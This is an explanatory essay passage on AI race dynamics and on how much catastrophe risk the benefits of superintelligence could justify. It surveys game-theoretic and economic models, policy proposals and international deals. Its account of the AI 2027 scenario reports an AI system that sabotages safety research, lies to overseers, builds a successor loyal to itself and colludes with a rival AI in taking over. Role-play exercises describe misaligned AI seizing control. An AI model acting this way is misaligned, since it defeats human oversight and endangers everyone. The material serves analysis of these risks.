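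Estimates of the risk depend as much on who answers as on how the question is worded. Three-quarters of the forecasters in a survey discussed by Epoch AI gave more than a 10% chance that human-level AI would lead to "extremely bad" outcomes such as extinction, but Epoch AI describes their views as fairly common within the AI safety community. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at about 0.4%. Individual answers ranged from less than one in a million to more than a third. The participants spent months exchanging arguments, with prizes for persuading others, but their estimates hardly converged.

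## Does racing make catastrophe more likely?

Racing probably makes these disasters more likely, because a developer who fears coming second has less reason to spend time and effort preventing them. The size of the increase depends on how close the competitors are and whether extra time would make AI safer. A developer that slows down alone could even increase the risk.

### Trading safety for speed

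*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of such a race. Each team has a capability, *c*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* builds the first powerful AI. The probability that this AI works as intended is the winning team's *s*; otherwise, it causes a disaster.

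A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't care who wins. If *e* is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose team A has a capability of 1.5, team B has 1.2, both know this, and *e* is 0.5. If A chose a safety level of 0.8, its score would be 0.7, and B could beat it with a safety level just under 0.5. Winning that way would be worth about 0.5 to B, while letting A win would be worth only 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, so B would cut its precautions and overtake. A has to lower its own safety until B no longer gains by doing this, which happens at

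$$s_A = \frac{c_A - c_B}{e} = \frac{0.3}{0.5} = 0.6$$

The chance of disaster is then 40%, although A would have chosen complete safety if it had no rival. If A's lead were only 0.1, the chance would be 80%. With the original lead, the chance would be 70% under full enmity, and A could choose complete safety if *e* were 0.3 or less.

The table gives the average chance of disaster when each team's capability is a random number between 0 and 2.

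| | Teams know nobody's capability | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, danger increases with the number of teams and the hostility between them. To the researchers' surprise, it also increases when teams know more about each other's capabilities. A team that can see a rival close behind cuts its precautions sharply, while teams without any such information all choose the same level of precaution.

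Adding teams can occasionally reduce the risk. When capability ranges up to 5, skipping precautions gains a team little. If each team also knows only its own capability, the chance of disaster at *e* = 0.5 falls from 3% with two teams to 1.3% with five. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is unlikely to beat four others.

Nobody can measure enmity, or how much speed a laboratory gains by giving up a unit of safety, so these percentages aren't forecasts. The teams choose only once and can't respond to each other, which affects the result about knowledge.

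### When would rivals hold back?

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can speed up or slow down AI development at any time. Safety research advances at a steady pace. If the more capable firm gets ahead of that research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

Suppose profits grow 10% a year if both firms race, and safety research moves at half the firms' top speed. If the firms keep to the pace of safety research, profits grow 5% a year with no risk. Racing is then better for the pair only if it brings a risk of disaster below about

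$$(1 - 0.5) \times 10\% = 5\% \text{ a year}$$

Each firm also has an incentive to speed up, because getting ahead takes profit from its rival. Fudenberg and Koh find that both firms race if the danger is low, and that racing is not stable if the danger is high enough. In between, either racing or not racing can be stable, depending on what each firm expects the other to do. Because the firms count only their own lost profits, they may race at levels of risk that everyone else would consider far too high.

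A simpler game has the same three ranges. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two players who always develop safely expect 59 points each. A player who switches to unsafe development against a safe opponent expects 121.6 points if there is no disaster. Switching therefore pays if the risk is below

$$1 - \frac{59}{121.6} \approx 51.5\%$$

Above that level of risk, two safe players have no reason to switch, but neither do two unsafe players until the risk reaches 92%, because a player who switches to safety alone expects only 5.4 points. The experiment's main finding was that falling behind drives people to develop unsafely. This suggests watching the laboratories in second and third place as closely as the leader.

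Fudenberg and Koh reach the opposite conclusion from Armstrong and colleagues about the effect of firms knowing each other's capabilities. They find that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their capabilities for a while, because a firm that cheats can build a bigger lead before its rival responds. Their assumption that firms respond to each other over time seems more realistic, since real laboratories watch and react to each other for years, and it favours openness about unreleased models.

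Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, gives illustrative numbers for a race between three laboratories. The laboratories take 18 months to get from an Automated Coder to top-expert-dominating AI, with a 75% chance of catastrophe on the way. If one rule set the pace for all three in their joint interest, the same step would take 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would fall to 6%. If the rule could add no more than a year, the chance would be 47%.

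The gap is so large because a racing laboratory asks a lot in return for waiting. It accepts another month of delay only if the month reduces the total danger (measured as accumulated risk) by at least

$$3 \times 0.25\% + 2 \times 0.5 \times 7.5\% \approx 8.3\%$$

The 0.25% is the cost of receiving profits a month later. Gan multiplies it by three because each laboratory counts only a third of the danger that its own speed adds. The rest comes from the fear of losing the commercial lead to two rivals, assuming that lead is worth half the industry's value and each month's head start raises a laboratory's odds against a rival by about 7.5%. A rule that applied to every laboratory would leave their relative positions unchanged, so only the 0.25% would remain.

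Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, then chose the 7.5% so that the laboratories in the model would race at that speed. The model therefore shows how much a race could matter if those figures are about right, but it isn't evidence that they are. It also assumes that safety researchers make good use of the extra months. If they learned nothing, waiting would only prolong the exposure to dangerous systems, and the laboratories wouldn't slow down even under a common rule.

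### A few months apart

By the standard of these models, the leading laboratories are uncomfortably close. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November 2026, scored 174 on Epoch AI's capabilities index, five points above the previous record. At the recent trend of 14 points a year, five points is about four months of progress. But eight days later, Epoch AI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied it. Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, ranked Google's Gemini 4 Neon third.

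Chinese developers aren't far behind. Sebastian Raschka (2026) calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best model anyone can download, was about three months behind the best closed models on 3 December. The best downloadable American model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. In October, Epoch AI estimated that open models were six to seven months behind in cybersecurity.

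These figures compare released models. The leading companies have stronger ones that they haven't released, so outsiders, and perhaps rivals, can't see the gaps that matter most for a race. The three-month gap may also be a poor guide to future gaps. A company can follow closely by copying methods that others have shown to work, but it may fall further behind once AI does the research and progress depends more on who has the chips.

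### Two votes of six to four

The scenario *AI 2027* depends on a decision made under this kind of pressure. In October 2027, researchers at OpenBrain, the fictional American leader, suspect that their newest system, Agent-4, is sabotaging safety research. The evidence is circumstantial, and DeepCent, a Chinese company, is only two months behind. A committee of executives and officials must decide whether to keep using Agent-4. The story then splits into two endings, each following a six-to-four vote.

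In the race ending, OpenBrain makes quick fixes that remove the warning signs without solving the problem. Agent-4 designs a successor that is loyal to Agent-4. China, now three months behind, offers large concessions in return for a pause, and OpenBrain's leaders ask the president why they should stop when they are winning. The American and Chinese AI systems eventually make a deal, and nearly everyone dies in 2030.

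In the slowdown ending, the committee restricts Agent-4 and brings in dozens of outside researchers, who catch it lying and get it shut down. Its replacement is easier to understand but less capable, speeding up research 20-fold instead of 70-fold, and OpenBrain loses its lead. The government restores the lead by closing the projects of five American rivals and having them sell most of their chips to OpenBrain, which raises OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power from 20% to 50%, against DeepCent's 10%. Humans are still in control when ASI arrives in April 2028, but a committee of ten to 20 politicians, officials and executives holds that control.

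Both endings of AI 2027 are invented, so comparing them illustrates the scenario's argument but doesn't test it. Caution works in the slowdown ending because researchers can find and fix the fault within months. Even in that ending, some researchers beg for more time when OpenBrain is about to go far beyond human level, and they don't get it because DeepCent is too close. AI 2027 says that the slowdown ending isn't a recommendation.

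### Striking first

Governments might go to war over superintelligence before anyone had built it. *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues) describes a "dominance doctrine", according to which the first country to build ASI could quickly and easily disarm the others. Automated research would keep widening its lead, and its AI would design weapons no rival could resist. A government that believes this about a competitor has a reason to attack while it still can.

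In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Kokotajlo compared a rival country getting superintelligence to a neighbour getting nuclear weapons. He thought it might be worse, since there are strong norms against using nuclear weapons but none against using superintelligence on other countries. In *AI 2027*, the White House asks for plans to bomb Chinese data centres. Hawks in Beijing want action against Taiwan, where one company makes over 80% of American AI chips.

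In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed using this fear as a deterrent. They called the idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. A country wouldn't try to dominate the world with AI because it would expect its rivals to sabotage the project, by hacking it or in the worst case by bombing data centres. To make this stable, governments would announce how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities, and let rivals see what was going on inside.

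Critics doubt that deterrence would work as well for AI as for nuclear weapons. A nuclear explosion is unmistakable, but a better training method may leave no visible trace, so a government might act too late or attack over a false alarm. Sabotage may only delay a project that has copies of its models elsewhere. The victim might also treat an attack on its data centres as the start of a war, and a threat that risks nuclear war isn't very believable.

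Limited sabotage has precedents. Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 without setting off a wider war, though Iraq had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. The proposal seems most useful for discouraging a secret dash for ASI while governments negotiate. As a permanent arrangement, it would require every government to keep judging its rivals' progress correctly.

### The case for keeping the lead

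Opponents of slowing down can appeal to the model in *Racing to the Precipice*. In the example with two teams, team A needed a lead of 0.5 to be completely safe, and with a lead of 0.1 it could reach a safety level of only 0.2. They can argue that a careful developer that uses up its lead early will have no time left for safety work when its systems become dangerous, so it should get as far ahead as possible now and do that work later.

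This argument holds only if the lead is long enough and the leader gives it up at the right moment. Kokotajlo thinks three months is nowhere near enough time to solve alignment, even with expert-level AI to help, and leads at the end of 2026 are about that long or shorter. A leader under pressure may also keep finding reasons to continue, as OpenBrain's managers do in the race ending.

A second argument is that if the most careful company slows down alone, it mostly helps a less careful one win. Gan's model partly supports this. In the model, when one laboratory slows down, its rivals slow down by less, and the industry gets much less safety than it would from a rule binding everyone. A small slowdown by one laboratory can even make rivals speed up if the prize for winning isn't large compared with the rest of the business.

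Kokotajlo answers that Chinese progress largely follows American progress, so slowing the United States would also slow China. That is plausible while Chinese companies learn from published methods and from the behaviour of American models. It would stop being true if they took the lead, which is why he wants an American slowdown to come with an immediate invitation for China to match it.

Critics also object that government intervention could mainly protect established firms and their profits. In November 2026 David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Dario Amodei's proposals for regulating AI "regulatory capture", meaning rules that an industry's biggest companies shape in their own favour (Axios, *AI leaders beg*). The suspicion is reasonable, because a risk assessment takes a much larger share of a small company's budget than of Anthropic's.

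Rules that protect incumbents can also make a race safer by limiting the number of competitors. In Gan's model, the chance of catastrophe is 53% with two racing laboratories, 75% with three and 81% with four. But having fewer competitors gives more power to the ones that remain, which carries its own risk of catastrophe. Some limits also don't favour incumbents. A cap on the size of training runs, for example, would restrict the companies that can afford the largest runs most.

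### Letters, pauses and laws

Gan's results suggest judging attempts to slow the race by whether they limit speed and whether they bind every leading laboratory, and no attempt so far does both.

Most attempts to slow AI development have been appeals. In 2023, experts and business leaders, including Elon Musk, signed an open letter asking for a six-month halt to the largest AI experiments, but the companies carried on. An October 2025 statement organised by the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, went further, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be safe and the public strongly supported building it. In "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter of July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to back an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. Fudenberg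 and Koh put the number of signatories above 1,300 by September.

Amodei called for a slowdown that month, and Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Musk supported him. Such public agreement among leaders of rival companies is striking, since the models predict that each would rather slow down with the others than alone. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei wrote that a law might include mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators working inside laboratories, and government power to block risky training. He opposes a general pause but suggests waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one.

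Such a wait would directly restrain an intelligence explosion by setting a minimum time for each round of self-improvement. Smaller improvements between rounds could get around the rule, depending on how the law defined "much stronger".

OpenAI has voluntarily paused some of its work. In August 2026 it announced a two-week pause in some of its training by trial and error. It then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of being ordered to. The pauses are evidence that a company will accept some delay during a race, but 11 days is a small part of even a three-month lead, and the pauses came only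 after failures.

On 29 September, six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. It commits them to safety controls and audits but sets no penalties and no limit on speed. They have until 31 December to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors, according to Reuters. Gan expects the race to continue at the same speed, because each company gains as much as before by speeding up. Audits could still reduce the danger. In Gan's model, making every laboratory raise safety research from 5% to 25% of its computing power lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 54%, even though the laboratories respond by racing faster.

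The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, would bind every company in the United States. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced AI development. The bill's reach depends heavily on which traits it counts as precursors, and the magazine *Reason* argued in November that it would criminalise today's AI. Congress hasn't passed it, and it wouldn't bind Chinese companies.

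### A deal designed for cheats

*AI 2040* proposes an agreement between the United States and China to solve that last problem. The AI Futures Project calls this the least bad plan it knows of. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes its four principles. The first is to buy time by prohibiting rapid intelligence explosions. The second is total transparency about research, with companies publishing their architectures, training methods and alignment techniques while customer conversations stay private. The third is to spread AI widely by letting companies in several countries catch up with the leaders. The fourth is to make progress reversible.

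Reversibility matters because computing power would keep growing during the deal. If the deal collapsed after several years, the race would restart with perhaps 10 or 100 times as many chips and move even faster. Each side would therefore be able to destroy the other's new data centres, either by using kill switches or by attacking data centres built in third countries. The United States might build in Mongolia and China in Canada, so that an attack wouldn't strike a nuclear power's own territory.

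The plan assumes that both governments will cheat if they can. Inspectors would watch the few factories that make AI chips and trace existing chips through sales records. Astral Codex Ten reports an estimate that inspectors could find 98.5% of the chips. The AI Futures Project calculates that a secret project using the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion. The first monitoring hardware would cost less than $10 billion and add between 0.1% and 1% to the price of each new data centre. China has a reason to agree because it is behind, and a deal that lets it catch up is better than losing the race.

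Openness is the most disputed part. In Gan's model, laboratories that immediately publish all their findings slow down to the pace that is best for them as a group, because none can get ahead. But a published method also helps secret projects and anyone else with enough chips. Kokotajlo insisted on total transparency, although some of his co-authors thought ordinary audits would probably be enough. He thinks total transparency is perhaps the part least likely to happen.

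*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a stricter deal, also led by the United States and China. It would limit the scale of training and ban dangerous research, to stop capabilities from advancing while letting people keep today's useful applications. *AI 2040* instead lets AI reach the level of top experts before pausing, partly so that these systems can work on alignment. Astral Codex Ten's main worry about a longer halt is that treaties don't last. The New START treaty on nuclear arms, for example, broke down over Ukraine in 2023 and expired in 2026.

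Kokotajlo's group has run about 100 role-playing exercises on the approach to superintelligence. Most games without a deal ended with AI systems able to take over if they were misaligned. In one, the AI systems at several companies recommended a pause, and the human executives told them to go faster. About ten games began with the two governments already interested in a deal, and these went much better on average. Roughly two of them failed after the players limited computing power without opening up research. Little alignment work got done, a new American government lifted the limits, and misaligned AI took over. The exercises are good at exposing gaps in a plan, but the players were guessing, and whoever played the AI decided whether it was aligned.

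Kokotajlo has changed his mind since publishing the plan and now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies before asking China to do the same. A government that has already made sacrifices is more convincing, and regulating first would give the United States some protection if the technology arrived before an agreement.

The group gives something like its plan a 5 to 20% chance of happening, and Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at about 15% even if it does. He compares this to playing Russian roulette with everyone. Under present racing conditions he thinks AI systems would more likely than not turn on people. If that means a 50% chance of catastrophe without a deal, the overall chance is

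$$0.05 \times 15\% + 0.95 \times 50\% \approx 48\%$$

with a deal at the low end of the range, and 43% at the high end. By his own numbers, then, the plan removes most of the danger in the worlds that adopt it but little of the danger overall, and making a deal one percentage point more likely reduces the total by about a third of a point.

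## How much risk would the benefits justify?

Under the assumptions economists use most often, extra wealth alone would justify only a few per cent risk of extinction. Longer lives could justify a much higher risk, at least for people who are alive now and would otherwise die of old age. If future generations count as much as people alive today, nearly any delay that makes superintelligence safer is worthwhile.

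### Getting 55 times richer

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023), the economist Charles Jones imagines an AI that makes everyone's consumption grow by 10% a year but also carries a yearly chance, δ, of killing everyone. People can stop using it at any time and keep what they have gained. How long they should go on depends on how much they value extra consumption, *c*. Jones uses a standard formula for this:

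$$u(c) = \bar u + \frac{c^{1-\gamma}}{1-\gamma}$$

Death counts as zero, and the constant ū makes life worth more than that. The exponent γ controls how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If γ is 1, a logarithm replaces the fraction, and every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, without limit. If γ is 2, wellbeing has a ceiling. With today's average American consumption set at 1, the formula becomes 7 − 1/*c*, so the ceiling is 7. The average American's wellbeing is now 6, and it would be 6.5 with twice the consumption and 6.9 with ten times as much.

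Jones gets the 6 from the amounts Americans pay to avoid small risks of death. Those amounts imply that a year of life is worth about $250,000, or six times an average person's yearly consumption of about $40,000. People should keep using the AI until the value of a year of life, as a multiple of yearly consumption, reaches the growth rate divided by δ. If δ is 1%, that threshold is 10.

With γ at 1, people would reach that point after 40 years, when they would be 55 times richer and would have accepted a one-in-three chance of extinction. With γ at 2, they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have run a 4% risk. With γ at 3, the risk is 2%. If δ is 2% instead of 1%, the stopping point falls to 5, which the average American has already passed, so the AI should never run.

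Poorer people have more reason to accept the risk. With γ at 2, someone who consumes half the American average values a year of life at only two and a half times their annual consumption, so they would still want to use the AI when δ is 2%.

Jones then considers a single gamble, taken when people first switch on the AI. In some versions AI also halves the death rate, which raises life expectancy from 100 years to 200. The table shows the highest chance of extinction worth accepting.

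| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and longer lives | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and longer lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

With γ at 2, going from 10% growth to infinite consumption justifies only about two more percentage points of risk. Whether AI could end scarcity or merely make everyone rich therefore hardly matters to this decision.

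Longer lives matter far more, because they don't run into the ceiling on wellbeing. In Jones's model, people discount the future by 1% a year for impatience and another 1% for the chance of dying. Halving the death rate lowers the total from 2% to 1.5%, which makes the future worth a third more. That alone would justify a risk of

$$1 - \frac{1.5}{2} = 25\%$$

Part of this gain comes from a larger population, since the birth rate stays the same while fewer people die.

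Economists usually set γ above 1. Jones finds values of 1 or below unappealing, because they would make infinite consumption worth any risk short of certain annihilation. But the evidence for γ comes from ordinary differences in income, and nobody has experience of being 55 times richer than an American. Setting γ above 1 also puts a ceiling on wellbeing, which means assuming that no future invention could make life vastly better than it is for comfortable people today.

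Jones leaves out the option of waiting while researchers make AI safer. Houlden (2024) added pauses to the model in *The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk*. In August 2025 he reported a coding error in those results, and with the corrected code, a pause is the best choice in some cases.

### Surgery for a fatal condition

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) is mainly about waiting to build superintelligence. Bostrom thinks building it is like a risky operation on someone who will die without it, since about 170,000 people die every day. He prefers this comparison to Russian roulette, which people sometimes use. He deliberately counts only the interests of people alive now, which philosophers call a person-affecting view.

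On average, those people have about 40 years left. Bostrom supposes that a successful superintelligence would keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the only choice were to launch now or never, launching would lengthen the average life as long as the chance *x* of killing everyone satisfied

$$(1-x) \times 1{,}400 > 40, \qquad \text{so} \qquad x < 97\%$$

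If the new medicine added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

People could also launch later, when safety research has made success more likely. Suppose the risk is 20% now and falls by a tenth each year. A year's wait takes two percentage points off the risk. But about 2.5% of people die during that year, and each of them would have had an 80% chance of a very long life, so the wait also costs about two points. The best delay turns out to be only eight months. In general, this model favours launching once the risk has fallen to

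$$P^* = \frac{m_0 - m_1}{m_0 + \kappa}$$

Here *m*<sub>0</sub> is the yearly death rate before superintelligence, *m*<sub>1</sub> is the rate after it, and κ is the rate at which safety work reduces the risk. If the risk falls by 10% a year, people should launch once it has fallen to 18.6%. If it falls by 50% a year, they should wait until it reaches 3.4%. If it falls by 1% a year, they should launch at 69%, because waiting gains them little.

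Bostrom thinks safety researchers will learn fastest just after they have a system capable of AGI to study. In one scenario, the risk then falls at a rate of 70% a year for about four months, 25% a year for the next year, and 5% a year for five years after that. The first 16 months cut the risk almost in half, and the following five years remove less than a quarter of what is left. The best pause in this scenario is 16 months if the risk starts at 20% or 50%, and a little over six years if it starts at 80%.

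He sums up the resulting strategy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should reach AGI quickly, then pause before they deploy it fully. In some versions of the model, even speeding up work before AGI helps, because the period of fast safety progress then starts sooner. This conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that safety progress will be fast in that period. It would be much weaker if a dangerous system could hide its faults from researchers or escape while they studied it.

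### Ten trillion lives a second

In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom reached a very different conclusion for people who count future generations. He estimated that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, has about ten trillion stars, and assumed that each could support ten billion people. Humanity would then lose more than ten trillion potential lives for each second it delayed settling the supercluster.

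That looks like an argument for haste, but extinction would cost all of those lives. Galaxies last for billions of years. If the future lasts one billion, losing 1% of it to delay means waiting

$$1\% \times 1{,}000{,}000{,}000 = 10 \text{ million years}$$

Cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point is therefore worth a delay of about that length, which is far longer than any delay people could realistically cause. Bostrom concluded that utilitarians who want as much wellbeing as possible should give safety absolute priority over speed.

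Thorstad, who also rejects the intelligence explosion hypothesis, doubts that reducing the risk is worth so much, because the astronomical figure depends on the danger being temporary. If humanity continues to face a 1% chance of extinction every year, its expected future is only about a century, and avoiding a 1% risk today adds about one year.

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström, who counts Bostrom among his main influences, criticizes the 2026 paper for leaving out future generations, although many people care about them, and for measuring lifespan and wellbeing when people's preferences are much broader. He also thinks policymakers may treat the results as advice despite any disclaimers from Bostrom. The paper is less of a reversal than it may appear, since Bostrom already wrote in the 2003 article that someone who cares only about existing people would have to balance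 safety against speed.

A critic commenting on a forum copy of the 2026 paper pointed out that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled humanity's survival on a slim chance of immortality. Bostrom replied that he doesn't think the person-affecting view is correct all things considered. He regards it as one part of a more plausible mixture of views, and thinks it useful to work out what each part implies.

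Even a small concern for future people makes the best delay much longer. Another commenter recalculated the case in which the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth a year, assuming people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for later generations. The best delay rose from eight months to 11 years. Those people could still expect to live about 1,000 years, so the sacrifice looks modest.

### Running through the minefield

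Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, argue that slowing technology down is often the wrong choice for someone who cares about the long-term future, because it can prolong the period of danger. Suppose that today's technology carries a 1% chance of catastrophe each year, and that the world will become safe after another 50 years of progress. The total risk is about 39%. If all technology advanced twice as fast, the dangerous period would last 25 years and the risk would be about 22%. Stopping progress altogether would leave the 1% annual risk in place forever, making a catastrophe eventually certain.

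Trammell and Aschenbrenner also expect richer societies to spend more on safety because, as in Jones's model, people who consume more value additional consumption less and their lives more. Risk could then rise at first and fall later, a pattern economists call a Kuznets curve. According to a forum summary of his work, Thorstad objected that an earlier version of the model treated consumption as the source of risk, when new technology is the more plausible source. In the 2024 version, risk depends on technology and policy, which they think answers his objection.

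Their argument is strongest for dangers that continue for as long as a technology exists, such as nuclear war, and much weaker for dangers that come from taking a new step. If building the first superintelligence carries a 10% chance of disaster whenever it happens, getting there sooner doesn't reduce the 10%. Speed can even increase the risk if safety work needs calendar time and doesn't accelerate with everything else. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example of this kind, in which faster growth lowers the chance of long-term survival to zero.

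That example seems closer to the present situation than their main model, since companies are speeding up AI in particular while much of alignment remains unsolved. The 2025 version of *Existential Risk and Growth* concludes more narrowly that the safest rate of technological growth is usually above zero and may be high. This is a good argument against stopping all technology, but it doesn't show that AI should advance as fast as possible.

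### When the verdict flips

The table varies the inputs to Bostrom's simplest model. The last column shows the delay that would give humanity the best chance of long-term survival, assuming other dangers carry a 0.1% yearly risk of extinction (an invented figure) until superintelligence removes them.

| Risk if launched now | Yearly fall in risk | Life expectancy after success | Best delay for people alive now | Best delay for long-term survival |
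|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 1,400 years | none | 16 years |
| 20% | 1% | 1,400 years | none | 79 years |
| 20% | 10% | 1,400 years | 8 months | 29 years |
| 20% | 50% | 1,400 years | 2.6 years | 7 years |
| 50% | 10% | 1,400 years | 9.4 years | 38 years |
| 20% | 10% | 60 years | 10.8 years | 29 years |
| 50% | none | 60 years | never launch | none |

The last row looks strange because the order of the two columns is reversed. People who would gain only 20 years shouldn't accept a 50% chance of death. But if waiting never makes superintelligence any safer, and nothing else can end the background danger, humanity's long-term chances are best if it takes the risk immediately. Few people would act on that conclusion, which is a reason to distrust the assumption that only superintelligence can end that danger.

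*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021), an earlier paper on the same trade-off, found that a risk of a few per cent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity. It also found that selfish people would accept more risk, so better safety techniques might simply lead them to launch AGI sooner.

### Invented numbers

Jones calls his yearly risks of 1% and 2% "completely made up", but with γ at 1, the best choice is 40 years of AI at the lower risk and none at the higher. Estimates of the chance of catastrophe from AI vary much more widely than this. The models can show which inputs matter, but governments can't use them to decide what to do until somebody has better estimates of those inputs.

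The pace of safety research is just as uncertain. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, works out how productive that research would have to be for a regulator to keep two promises, a cap on catastrophe risk of roughly 1% a month and a delay of no more than a year. In his main scenario, the final model would be 57 times too dangerous, so researchers would have to halve the danger almost six times. At the productivity he assumes, that takes about 17 months even if all the computing power goes to safety. Development at full speed takes 18 months, as in his model of the race, so the deadline allows 30. Research must therefore be at least

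$$\frac{17.2}{30} \approx 57\%$$

as productive as he assumes, or no rule can keep both promises.

If the research is somewhat better than that minimum, a laboratory could do safety work first and develop the AI afterwards. Gan calculates that this would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 8%, while customers would lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services. He doesn't convert the risk and the loss into a common unit, but with γ at 2 or 3, the lower risk looks clearly worth the loss. In Jones's model, an 8% risk would still be too high unless AI also lengthened lives.

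### Who agreed to the operation?

Häggström's most serious objection is that Bostrom's paper doesn't mention consent. Surgeons normally get a patient's consent before operating, and launching superintelligence would put everyone in the patient's position. He accepts that requiring every person on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, and suggests that developers should at least need the support of a solid majority of the world's population.

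Bostrom's model shows why people would disagree. If the risk falls by a tenth each year, someone with ten years left to live should want to launch when it reaches 48%, while someone with 60 years left should wait until it reaches 13%. Bostrom points out that people who are old, ill or poor generally have more to gain from an early launch, so a delay would also be a real loss for people who hadn't agreed to it. But most people think that exposing someone to a new danger needs a stronger justification than failing to provide a cure.

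The average also doesn't show who would benefit. If only 1% of people received the 1,400-year lifespan and everyone else kept their 40 years, average life expectancy would be 53.6 years. The highest acceptable risk in the launch-or-never model would drop from 97% to 25%, and 99% of people would face that risk without gaining any years.

Finally, people could get some of AI's benefits without building superintelligence. Several commenters on Bostrom's paper argued that less powerful AI could greatly improve medicine, and in the scenario *AI 2040*, very rapid growth occurs years before superintelligence. Suppose such AI doubled people's remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 80. If the risk from superintelligence started at 20% and fell by a tenth each year, the best delay would increase from eight months to six and a half years, even for someone who cared only about people alive now. Bostrom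 agrees that a breakthrough against ageing would justify longer waits, but he doubts that AI short of superintelligence would reduce deaths quickly, because clinical trials take time. Developers would also have to stop at that level of AI for years, though each would have a commercial reason to go further.
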